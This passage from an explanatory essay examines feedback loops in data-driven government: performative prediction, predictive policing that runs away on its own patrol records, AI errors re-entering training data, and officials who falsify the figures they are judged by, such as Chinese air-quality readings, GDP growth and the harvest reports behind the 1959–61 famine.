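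Hardt offers a second method for agencies that need only a ranking. The agency rescales all the scores to the same overall size after each round. This recovers the right order however strong the echo is, but the proof covers only an echo that reinforces the score. If a high score tends to prevent the outcome, as when inspections lead to repairs, the agency has to use the penalty instead.

In public use, the ranking can go wrong if the echo is stronger for some cases than for others. With a penalty of 1, a building with a signal of 3 and no echo scores 1.5, while a less dangerous building with a signal of 2 and a β of 1 scores 2. Settling may also take a long time. Hardt mentions clicks that are 90 percent due to display and 10 percent due to quality. If this means a β of 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error.

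The stable signal also may not measure what the city wants to achieve. If frightened tenants never call the city, whatever its model does, their silence is part of that signal and retraining will preserve it. Hardt's analysis also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, which is not true of an inspectorate that sees results only from the buildings it visits.

### How much data does a reliable range need?

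An agency can report a range of values meant to contain the truth, say, nine times out of ten, instead of a single prediction. The standard method, conformal prediction, sets the width of the range from how far past predictions missed. It assumes that future cases resemble those past ones, and that assumption fails if a new rule changes how people behave.

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) calculate how much more data an agency needs for the range to be valid once the rule has settled. They measure the reaction by L, the most that the probability of any event can change when the rule changes by one unit. L is different from the sensitivity in ρ. For a given shortfall from the promised reliability, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)².

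| Reaction L | Data needed, compared with no reaction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 11 times |
| 0.9 | 100 times |

In the example of a lender with a cutoff, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by how densely applicants cluster at the cutoff. If a loan changes the chance of default by 20 percentage points and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is 0.2 and the lender needs about 1.6 times as much data. Gaming tends to crowd applicants near the cutoff, and if they are four times as dense there, L is 0.8 and the lender needs about 25 times as much.

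Once L reaches 1, no method can guarantee a range that is both valid and informative. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove this with two imaginary worlds in which predictions are nearly self-fulfilling. In one, the true chance of an event is always slightly higher than predicted, say by one percentage point, and in the other it is slightly lower. At a prediction of 50 percent, the true chances are 51 and 49 percent, which are hard to tell apart in a modest sample. But retraining drives the prediction up to 99 percent in the first world and down to 1 percent in the second. However much data an agency plans to collect, the gap between the worlds can be too small for the agency to tell which one it is in.

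Below 1, the agency can retrain until the rule is close to stable, then freeze it and draw a fresh sample to set the range. The range's reliability then falls by at most L times the distance between the frozen rule and the stable one. An agency that checks its ranges only on data from the previous rule does not have this assurance.

### Forecasts that anticipate the decision

In all of these examples, people react to a rule after it takes effect. But some signals change beforehand, because the people who produce them try to predict what the government will do.

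A central bank could set interest rates by watching private forecasts of inflation, from surveys or bond prices. The appeal is that forecasters collect information the bank may lack. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford examined this idea in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), a theoretical paper that does not involve AI. They found that if the bank adjusts interest rates until forecasters expect inflation to be exactly on target, there is typically no equilibrium, meaning that no combination of policy and forecasts is consistent with everyone understanding what everyone else is doing.

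If a central bank's policy succeeded in keeping the inflation forecast at its 2 percent target, the forecast would be 2 percent every month, whether or not an oil shock was coming. A bank that relied only on the forecast couldn't detect the shock or offset it. Forecasters who knew about the shock would therefore expect inflation to miss the target, and their forecast would no longer be 2 percent.

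A small invented model shows how the information drains away as the bank reacts more strongly. Let

inflation = 2 + shock − tightening,

where forecasters can see the shock and the bank can't. The bank tightens by k for each point by which the forecast exceeds 2. Forecasters take this into account, so their forecast exceeds 2 by only shock/(1 + k). With a shock of 2 points, the forecast is 3 percent when k is 1, 2.2 percent when k is 9 and 2.02 percent when k is 99.

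The bank could still work out the shock from the last of these figures if surveys were free of errors, but they aren't, and the bank multiplies those errors by k. If the shock has a standard deviation of 1 and the survey error one of 0.1, the variance of inflation is 1 when the bank ignores the forecast. It falls to 0.14 when k is about 2.5, rises to 0.82 when k is 9, and passes 1 when k is 10. Relying too heavily on the forecast therefore makes it useless to the bank, even though it was very accurate before the bank used it.

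Bernanke and Woodford found that looser rules, in which the bank responds to forecasts without trying to hold them exactly on target, are especially likely to allow many equilibria. Suppose that under some rule this year's gap between inflation and its target is always twice the gap that people expect next year. If people expect gaps of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 in successive years, they turn out to be right, because each gap is twice the next. They would also be right if they expected 8, 4, 2 and 1, or no gap at all. Nothing in the economy determines which of these happens, so inflation can move simply because people expect it to.

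Bernanke and Woodford accept that private forecasts can contain useful information, but conclude that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

A city can lose information by retraining its inspection model. Suppose the model learns that old boilers are dangerous, and the city gets them all repaired before they fail. In the following year's data, buildings with old boilers are as safe as any others. The retrained model gives boilers no weight, the city stops checking them, and after a few years they begin to fail again.

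## What happens when the rule's own decisions produce its data?

The city's repairs worked, so it lost its evidence that old boilers were dangerous. Police can lose evidence more directly, because officers discover crime only where they go. Predictive policing uses past crime records to direct patrols, so its own decisions partly produce its data.

### Two districts that differ by 10 percent

Suppose a police force covers two districts, A and B. District A has 10 percent more crime, so a patrol there discovers 10 percent more offences than a patrol in B. The force splits its patrols evenly in the first month, then divides them each month in proportion to the previous month's discoveries.

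The first month brings 110 discoveries in A for every 100 in B, so A gets 52.4 percent of the next patrols, which matches its share of the crime. But in the second month A has more patrols as well as more crime per patrol, so the ratio rises to 121 to 100. The rule counts the same difference again every month:

patrols in A / patrols in B = 1.1^(number of reallocations).

A gets 76 percent of the patrols after 12 rounds, 91 percent after 24 and 99 percent after 48, although it never has more than 52.4 percent of the crime.

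If the districts have equal crime, the ratio stays wherever it starts. Suppose a clerical mistake gives A 60 percent of the initial records. A then gets 60 percent of the patrols, which make 60 percent of the discoveries, so the mistake persists even though every later record is accurate. Each month's data seem to confirm the split.

In practice, chance also changes the split of patrols a little each month, and nothing corrects the change. If two equally risky districts start with equal patrols and there are about 100 discoveries a month, it takes about 140 months, on average, before one district has a month with no discoveries and permanently loses its patrols.

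Whether 91 percent is too much depends on the goal. If the force only wants to discover as many offences as possible, and the hundredth patrol in a district finds as much as the first, it should send every patrol to A. But 91 percent is too much if the force wants to match patrols to crime, or if crime might rise in B, where there would soon be no patrols to detect it.

The loop weakens if patrols prevent crime. Suppose sending all the patrols to a district cuts its crime by 20 percent, and sending fewer cuts it by proportionally less. A's share of the patrols then settles at 71 percent, where a patrol discovers as many offences in one district as in the other. If sending all the patrols would cut a district's crime by less than about 9 percent, A still ends up with all of them.

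### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a version of this loop that includes chance. An urn holds red balls for recorded crimes in one district and black balls for those in the other. Each day the police force draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

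When both districts have the same crime rate, the force never learns this, because the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a 50 percent chance that one of the districts ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the red share has about a 95 percent chance of ending between 50 and 70 percent.

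When two districts have different crime rates, the one with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that this is certain even if an officer's chance of discovering a crime is 10 percent in one district and 11 percent in the other.

The proof does not show how long the runaway takes. If the urn keeps every ball and starts with equal numbers, the higher-rate district typically reaches 91 percent only after the other district's records have grown about ten billion-fold. The monthly rule reaches 91 percent in 24 rounds because it uses only the latest month's data. Keeping older data therefore slows the runaway, but it also preserves old mistakes.

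Ensign and colleagues based their simulations on drug crime data from Oakland, California. They compared the district with the most recorded incidents, 609, separately with the runner-up, which had 379, and with a randomly chosen district that had 7. The estimated true rates were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. Each ball in the urn had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, so old records gradually lost their influence. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the top district moved towards 100 percent in both comparisons, although that district had only 57 percent of the estimated crime in the first pair and 61 percent in the second.

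They also tested the algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold predictions to police forces. The algorithm treats crime somewhat like earthquakes, in that each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. When they retrained it daily on the previous 180 days of simulated data, its predictions varied wildly between runs, without settling at the true rates or reliably concentrating on one district.

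### What do calls from residents change?

Residents can report crimes wherever the patrols happen to be. When Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn, the district with less crime keeps producing records and never loses all its patrols. Their formula gives the following long-run splits for discovery rates of 10 and 11 percent, if residents' reports reflect true crime rates:

| Weight on residents' reports | Patrols sent to the higher-crime district |
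|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% (the correct share) |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the error without removing it. The remaining error is small in the last few rows but grows when the districts differ more. With equal weights and the estimated Oakland rates, their formula gives the top district 60 percent instead of 57, or 66 instead of 61.

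Victims or witnesses report about 80 percent of the crimes known to police, and officers on the scene account for about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). If the urn received records in that proportion, the higher-crime district would get about 52.6 percent of the patrols, almost exactly the right share. The danger is much greater for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. The urn may also understate the danger, because the simulated PredPol algorithm still went wrong when it received many reports from residents.

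Reports can be biased too. If two districts have equal crime but residents report 60 percent of it in one and 40 percent in the other, a rule that uses only reports sends 60 percent of patrols to the first district. This split does not grow, but it never corrects itself. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of error in a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others. Two models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. Neither simulation run included feedback from patrols.

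### Correcting for where the patrols went

The simplest correction in the two-district example is to divide each district's discoveries by its number of patrols. If 60 patrols find 60 offences in one district and 40 find 40 in the other, both districts average one offence per patrol, so the force should split its patrols evenly.

Ensign and colleagues do this by discarding some records at random. If the rule sends the officer to A 90 percent of the time, the force discards 90 percent of the discoveries made in A and 10 percent of those made in B. The chance of visiting A and keeping a discovery made there is then 0.9 × 0.1, which equals the 0.1 × 0.9 for B, so the records the force keeps reflect the crime rates rather than the patrols. The force keeps all residents' reports, because they do not depend on where the officer went.

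A police force could apply this correction without access to the software's inner workings, since it only changes the input data. In the simulations, the corrected urn settled at the true rates, while the corrected PredPol algorithm remained noisy but fluctuated around them.

With a 90–10 split of patrols and equal crime, discarding wastes 82 percent of the force's discoveries. The force could instead keep them all and weight each one by the inverse of the chance of a patrol, as survey statisticians do with unequal samples. But if B gets 1 percent of the patrols, one discovery there counts as much as 99 in A, so a single chance discovery can change the estimate a lot. If B gets no patrols, reweighting can't help, and the force would have to send some there at random.

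The correction also assumes that patrols discover crime in proportion to how much there is. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but officers in A stop more people and so record 20 percent more offences per visit. The correction prevents a runaway, but A still gets 54.5 percent of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail when discoveries and reports do not track true crime. They analyse only two districts, and suggest that many small ones could be technically harder to handle.

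### Drug arrests in Oakland

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), an earlier study of how far police records differ from actual crime. Since no complete record of crime exists, Lum and Isaac estimated drug use from a 2011 national health survey. They applied the survey's results to a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each square on a map.

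Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but in 2010 the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents were largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

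This disparity came entirely from arrests that police had already made. It did not involve a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols did not yet affect the records. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, then fed the new total back into the algorithm. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the gap between the predicted rate in the targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing.

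The first result is better supported. It relies on national survey answers to estimate local drug use, but the survey would have to be very wrong to account for a 200-fold difference in arrests. The second depends on the 20 percent figure, which Lum and Isaac assumed to see what would follow. No officer acted on these predictions, as The Markup (2021) also notes.

In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol responded that it did not predict drug crimes, since police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. In defending its product, the company also conceded that such data are unsafe to use.

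### What could the Los Angeles trial detect?

The best evidence from actual patrols comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which analysed arrests from a trial that ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler disclose that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The researchers chose at random whether the map came from the algorithm or from a police analyst, and officers did not know which. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. After excluding days when the analyst was absent, Brantingham and colleagues had 510 division-days to compare.

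With an average amount of patrolling, reported crime fell by 7.4 percent on the algorithm's days and 3.5 percent on the analyst's. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. On the algorithm's days, total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions but fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in Foothill.

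The trial could detect a large, immediate change in who was arrested when officers followed the algorithm instead of an analyst. It could not show whether arrests under either method were fair, because both methods might have been equally biased. Arrest data also leave out stops and searches, which the researchers could not measure.

A runaway loop would have been especially hard to detect because the two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions. Any records that patrols created on an algorithm day could influence the next day's map, whichever method produced it. A bias that built up slowly would therefore probably have appeared on both kinds of day, leaving little difference between them. Semsar and colleagues make the related criticism that the trial did not examine where police became concentrated after long use of the algorithm.

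The algorithm also used property crimes reported mostly by the public, which should weaken the loop. The Los Angeles and Oakland results therefore do not contradict each other. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or offences that officers pursue at their discretion. The doubling of arrests inside the boxes suggests why, since those arrests would have drawn more patrols to the same places if the algorithm had used them as input.

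### Is the older method any better?

Semsar and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that Baltimore's police had used predictive tools since about 2018, and that nobody had evaluated the tools' likely long-term effects there beforehand. Independent evidence from working systems is scarce elsewhere too, which The Markup attributed in 2021 to companies not releasing their raw data.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. They compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, an older method that maps recent crimes and sends officers where those crimes are densest. One hot-spot version used a month of records and the other a year. In the simulation, each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime there, so three officers together had an 87.5 percent chance.

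The researchers tested eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported anything. PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight. In five it also had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods. Hot-spot policing formed feedback loops as well, so a police force cannot avoid the problem by rejecting trained models alone.

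PredPol's early advantage may not last. By the final day, the hot-spot method with a year of records detected the most crime in six of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster overall, which could make it worse in the long run. That conclusion depends on the measure, because the one-month hot-spot method changed fastest in most settings when measured by average police share.

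In some settings, the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland. A runaway loop strengthens whatever differences the records and the method contain, so its direction can vary from city to city. The simulation treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crime there was, so it could show how patrols distort later data but not how distorted the original records already were.

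Semsar and colleagues describe a simpler test that isolates the feedback. Chapman and others ran PredPol's algorithm on artificial crimes scattered evenly at random. Hotspots appeared when the simulated patrols affected the data, but not when the researchers removed that effect.

### When AI systems learn from what they wrote

Public information can form a similar loop. Suppose a language model drafts a city web page that wrongly says inspectors don't deal with boilers. Tenants repeat the error online, and the model's next version trains on their posts.

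Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this process with two kinds of error, one in what people believe and one in what AI systems produce:

next social error = (1 − δ) × [α × (1 − μ) × social error + μ × (1 − κ) × AI error]

next AI error = γ × AI error + (1 − γ) × social error.

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and α is how much people amplify errors when they pass them on. Checking and forgetting remove a fraction δ of the error, and a regulator filters out a fraction κ of the AI error before people see it. An AI system keeps a fraction γ of its old error when it retrains.

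Errors die out if

(1 − δ) × [α × (1 − μ) + μ × (1 − κ)] < 1,

and small errors grow if the left side exceeds 1. As with ordinary retraining, everything depends on whether one round of the loop shrinks or enlarges a disturbance. The value of γ changes the speed but not the threshold.

Suppose α is 1.5 and δ is 0.2. Without AI, errors grow by 20 percent a round. If AI supplies a fifth of people's information, the left side is 1.12, and a regulator has to filter out three quarters of the AI error to bring the left side down to 1. If AI supplies two fifths, filtering out an eighth is enough, and at one half no filtering is needed. More AI reduces the need for filtering here because, in the formula, information is amplified when people repeat it to each other, but not when they have just received it from AI.

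In Bos and Bosi's model, AI cannot destabilise a society that was stable without it. If α × (1 − δ) is below 1, the left side of the condition is an average of two numbers below 1, even with κ at zero. So when errors would die out without AI, the formula never requires any filtering, however much AI people use. Bos and Bosi conclude instead that greater use of AI calls for stronger filtering in this case.

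AI can still make errors last much longer. With α at 1 and δ at 0.2, an error halves in about three rounds without AI. If AI supplies half of people's information unfiltered and keeps 90 percent of its old error at each retraining, the error eventually takes about 23 rounds to halve. People correct most of their beliefs, but the AI system keeps reintroducing mistakes it learned earlier.

The contagion model is purely theoretical. Bos and Bosi do not estimate its parameters from data, so a government can't use the threshold to judge how close it is to instability. The equations are also an approximation for small errors, so they can show when such errors begin to grow but not how large they eventually become.

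## What happens when officials report the numbers they are judged by?

In many governments, officials supply the figures their own promotions depend on, so they gain when an error makes those figures look better. Bos and Bosi's model of errors that pass between people and AI systems does not cover this case, because nobody in it gains from an error.

Suppose a ministry sets each county's harvest target at last year's reported harvest plus 5 percent, and promotes the county leaders who meet it. One county's harvest starts at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year. In the first year, the county harvests 102, but the target is 105, so the leader reports 105. That report raises the next target to about 110, while the actual harvest rises only to 104. If the leader keeps reporting whatever the target requires, the gap between the reported and actual harvests widens every year.

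| Year | Target and reported harvest | True harvest | Change since last year's report if the leader now tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 102 | +2% |
| 3 | 116 | 106 | −4% |
| 5 | 128 | 110 | −9% |
| 10 | 163 | 122 | −21% |

A leader who reports honestly in year 5 must announce a 9 percent fall even though the harvest rose. A newly appointed leader inherits the same problem without having told any of the earlier lies. Targets ratchet upward because each inflated report raises the next target and nothing lowers it again.

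The ratchet depends on the ministry basing its targets on reports. If the ministry measured the harvest itself and asked for 5 percent more than the true figure, an honest leader would still miss the target by about 3 percent every year, but the shortfall would not grow.

Officials can also under-report. If the ministry takes more grain from counties that report more, a leader who reports less keeps more. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes both under-reporting and over-reporting by local leaders in China. Some under-reported harvests to please local peasants, to keep the hidden grain or to lower the government's expectations for the following year. Others over-reported to meet a target or win promotion. Whether a leader reports too much or too little depends on whether he or she gains more from a good record or from having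 to hand over less grain.

In the cases below, people set the targets and applied the rules. The only automated step was sending air-quality readings to the central government in China.

### China's air-quality monitors

Chinese city leaders have had targets for clean air as well as economic growth, and meeting these targets helps them get promoted. For years, their own environmental bureaus collected the air-quality readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number.

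The central government then automated the network. Cities kept the same equipment for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), but the readings now went to the central government in real time, and a station whose readings differed from those of nearby stations triggered an alert. One group of cities had to switch by January 2013 and another by January 2014. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities.

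Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level after automation. Satellites would have recorded more haze if the air had suddenly become that much dirtier, but Greenstone and colleagues found no jump in the satellite data and no significant jump in readings from American consulates in five Chinese cities. By an earlier estimate they cite, a permanent difference of this size would shorten the average life in China by more than two years.

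The deadlines fell in winter, when air pollution in China is worst, so the season could have caused part of the jump. Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for season and weather, and also compared cities that automated in January 2013 with cities that had not yet automated. Reported PM10 in the automated cities stayed roughly 24 to 32 percent higher over the following year.

Falsification varied considerably between cities. Of the 74 cities with enough good data to examine separately, 33 had a statistically significant jump. Poorer cities and cities with dirtier air were more likely to have under-reported, while an index of corruption convictions explained little of the variation. This suggests pressure to meet the target mattered more than general dishonesty.

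Officials also seem to have focused their manipulation on PM10, which determined the official pollution index more than 90 percent of the time. When the network switched over, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. This roughly matches Frankel and Kartik's model of gaming, in which people distort a piece of data more when a decision gives it more weight.

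The false readings also varied less than the true ones. The standard deviation of monthly PM10 rose by around 42 percent after automation, so an analyst who judged data quality by steadiness would have preferred the falsified series.

### Tampering after automation

Real-time reporting made it hard to alter a reading on its way to the central government, but local staff still ran the stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes a case in Xi'an in which officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low, then put it back when pollution rose. Elsewhere, officials sprayed water near the sensors.

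In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid. But these firms also sold monitoring equipment and services to cities, so a city could still offer its monitor business. Fisman and colleagues examined cities and firms that did business with each other at some point between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the probability that a city signed a contract with its own monitoring firm in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other firms, from a base of 12.5 percent.

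After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, depending on the measure, but satellite data showed no significant change.

The age of city leaders provides further evidence. By convention, city-level officials older than 57 are unlikely to be promoted. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary would be 57 or younger at the 2018 national congress, when many promotions were due. The increase was much smaller in cities whose secretary would be 58.

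Fisman and colleagues infer collusion from these patterns but have no direct evidence of a deal between any city and its monitor. Cities also chose whether to sign contracts, so those that did may have differed in other ways. But reported pollution did not drift up or down before the contracts, as it probably would have if the firms had been extorting business or if cities had been rewarding earlier favours. The fall of a few percent is much smaller than the earlier jump of 35 percent. Although the two figures come from different methods and partly different pollutants, they suggest that automation and outsourcing made falsification harder but did not end it.

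False readings changed what cities did about pollution. After giving its monitoring firm a contract, a city penalised fewer factories within 15 kilometres of a station for air pollution, relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Penalties for water and noise pollution showed no such pattern.

Unmanipulated readings can distort enforcement too. Yang, Lin and colleagues found in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (2024) that after monitoring was automated, local governments concentrated on the areas around the monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2 percent compared with areas farther away. The effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant, according to a summary of the study in HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025). The two sets of findings are consistent if officials clean the air around a monitor only when they can't alter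 its reading.

American local governments respond to monitoring schedules as well. The federal Clean Air Act allows some monitors to run only one day in six. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that air in these areas is significantly worse on the other five days. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* found that one monitor in Jersey City took about a third fewer samples on days when the authorities had warned of bad air. In both cases, even if nobody falsifies a reading, the record is wrong because of which days it covers, much as police records are wrong because of where the patrols went.

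### Economic growth and night lights

National governments can also inflate their economic growth figures, since voters, lenders and rival politicians judge them by growth. No higher authority measures their economies, so an outside check has to use data from another source.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared the growth in gross domestic product (GDP) that governments reported with changes in the light that satellites record at night. Nights tend to get brighter as economies grow, and governments would find this light hard to falsify. The data cover 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so they would report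 a true rate of 2 percent as 2.7 percent.

An exaggeration of that size adds up. If a government reported growth of 2.7 percent instead of the true 2 percent for twenty years, with each year's figure building on the last, it would end up overstating the size of its economy by about 15 percent. It could stop adding to the error by reporting the true 2 percent the next year. To correct the whole error at once, the government, like the county leader who decides to tell the truth, would have to announce that the economy had shrunk, in this case by more than a tenth.

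The estimate relies on the assumption that, without falsification, a given increase in night-time light would mean the same growth in GDP under both kinds of government, after adjusting for other differences between countries. An autocracy that grew mainly through activities that produce little light at night would appear to overstate its growth even if its figures were correct.

In an earlier version of the study, Martinez tested several rival explanations of this kind, including differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification, and none explained the gap. He also found that the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost eligibility for foreign aid. This pattern is harder to explain by such differences, because there is no obvious reason why the relationship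 between light and output should change before an election.

The 35 percent is an average, so nobody can use it to correct a single country's figures. It also measures how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do, so it leaves out any exaggeration common to both. Light also cannot show who inflated a figure, which could be a president's office or hundreds of local officials who each added a little.

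### The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961

False growth figures mislead the people who read them, but in China in the late 1950s the government also used production figures to decide how much food to take from each region. The famine that began in 1959 killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people in about three years, most of them in the countryside.

A shortage of food alone can't explain so many deaths. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day after the government took its grain from the 1959 harvest. They estimate that the average person, counting children and old people, needed about 800 to stay alive. Millions starved because some places had far less than the average. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person.

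Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the government collected grain. It aimed to take everything beyond what each area needed for food and seed, so it took a larger share from productive areas. It set the amounts at the start of the year, before the harvest. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so the amounts were based on output from two or more years earlier. Farming collectives had to deliver these amounts even if too little remained for their own members.

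Meng and colleagues illustrate the effect with two rural regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. Harvests are normal in four years out of five and 20 percent smaller in the fifth. The government sets fixed deliveries that would give all three places equal amounts on average.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
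| Fixed delivery to the government | 106 | 29 | – |
| Food in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year there are 336 tons in all, enough to give each place 112 tons. But Region A, which grows the most, goes hungry. It lost 50 tons to the bad harvest, compared with 34 in Region B, and its delivery did not change.

A fixed delivery puts the whole loss on the people who grew the grain. Region A's harvest falls by 20 percent, but its food falls by 35 percent. If the government had instead taken a fixed share of each region's harvest, with the shares chosen to give the same result in a normal year, Region A would have had 115 tons in the bad year, Region B 113 and the city 108. Everyone would have had enough, but the government would have needed to know the current harvest.

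Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths to the procurement system. They projected each province's output from its harvest two years earlier and its recent growth, as they think the government did, and measured how far the actual harvest fell short. Death rates rose with the size of the shortfall. They then compared the deaths predicted with and without these shortfalls to estimate the system's share.

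Officials inflated the government's harvest figures during the Great Leap Forward, China's campaign of rapid industrialisation that began in 1958. Researchers studying the famine therefore estimated harvests from weather, soil, farmland and population. They also checked their pattern of deaths against the 1990 census, using the number of survivors born in each year to see where the famine was worst.

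Meng and colleagues call their calculation crude. It treats each province as a single unit and can't separate the harm done by taking too much grain from the harm done by sending relief too late. It also leaves more than half of the deaths to be explained by other causes. They cite an estimate by Kung and Chen that political radicalism, which led some provincial leaders to take more grain, accounts for about 16 percent.

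### Inflated reports or an inflexible rule?

The Chinese government blamed local leaders for the famine, saying that their inflated reports had led it to overestimate the harvest. Meng and colleagues accept that many leaders exaggerated, but argue that exaggeration can't explain why the more productive places suffered most. Productive provinces pursued the Great Leap policies less zealously than others, by most of their measures.

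Their two-region example helps to separate the effect of exaggeration from that of a bad harvest. If exaggeration raises expected harvests by 10 percent in both regions, Region A has 84 tons in a bad year instead of 94. In a normal year it still has 134. Exaggeration would have to exceed 42 percent before Region A went hungry in a normal year. In this example, moderate exaggeration makes a famine worse but does not cause one. These percentages are invented and would change with the size of the harvests.

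Meng and colleagues argue that a flexible system would have prevented the famine by adjusting deliveries once the harvest was in. That would have worked only if the government could have learned the real size of the harvest. If it had adjusted deliveries to inflated reports, it would have taken even more.

The government's distrust of its officials may have helped keep the system inflexible. Meng and colleagues point out that a fixed delivery gives a local leader less reason to lie, because this year's report does not change what the government takes this year. In terms of the gaming model, the government gave current reports a weight of zero, which protected it from false reports but also kept it from responding to true reports of a bad harvest.

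The ratchet may have operated here too. The share of the harvest that the government took rose by about a quarter in 1958 and by slightly more in 1959. Meng and colleagues say this could have happened because local leaders were inflating their reports or because the government was learning how much each region could really produce, but their data do not show which.

### Why did the error kill so many people?

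Rural families had almost nothing to fall back on when they had to deliver too much grain. The government had banned private stores of grain and private markets, and it prevented peasants from leaving for places with more food.

The government also aimed to take nearly all the grain beyond basic needs, so any overestimate of the harvest cut into those needs. Each kilogram of overestimate left a province with about half a kilogram less grain in ordinary years and about 0.7 kilograms less during the famine.

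Bad news reached the leadership slowly, and the leadership did not want to believe it. A purge in 1957 had removed many able officials, including statisticians who projected harvests. Mao Zedong had also cut meetings of the Standing Committee, the small group that made nearly all procurement decisions, from twice a week to six times a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised concerns about a possible famine. Many leaders did not believe that harvests had fallen. Others argued that any fall was due to weak enforcement of collective farming, which implied that the policy should be enforced more strictly.

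Local grain stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. The government did not respond systematically until the summer, and ended the famine only in 1961, when it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside. Afterwards it largely kept its system of fixed deliveries but cut the share it took from almost 30 percent of the harvest in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965. This left the countryside with more grain to fall back on when a forecast was wrong, without requiring better data.

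The famine is an extreme case, but it may not be unique. Meng and colleagues see a similar pattern in the Soviet famine of 1932 to 1933, when death rates were also higher in productive regions. They present the comparison as a subject for further research.

### What would automation change?

The effect of automation depends on which part of the system a government automates. China's air-quality reform automated measurement, which reduced local officials' influence over the data. A trustworthy automatic estimate of the 1959 harvest could have shown the government that it was demanding too much grain before it collected any. If the government had automated only the collection, it would have enforced the same mistaken demands more reliably.

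Automation would also speed up a ratchet. A ministry that revised its targets monthly instead of yearly would reach the last row of the county's table in ten months, possibly before auditors had checked any harvest.

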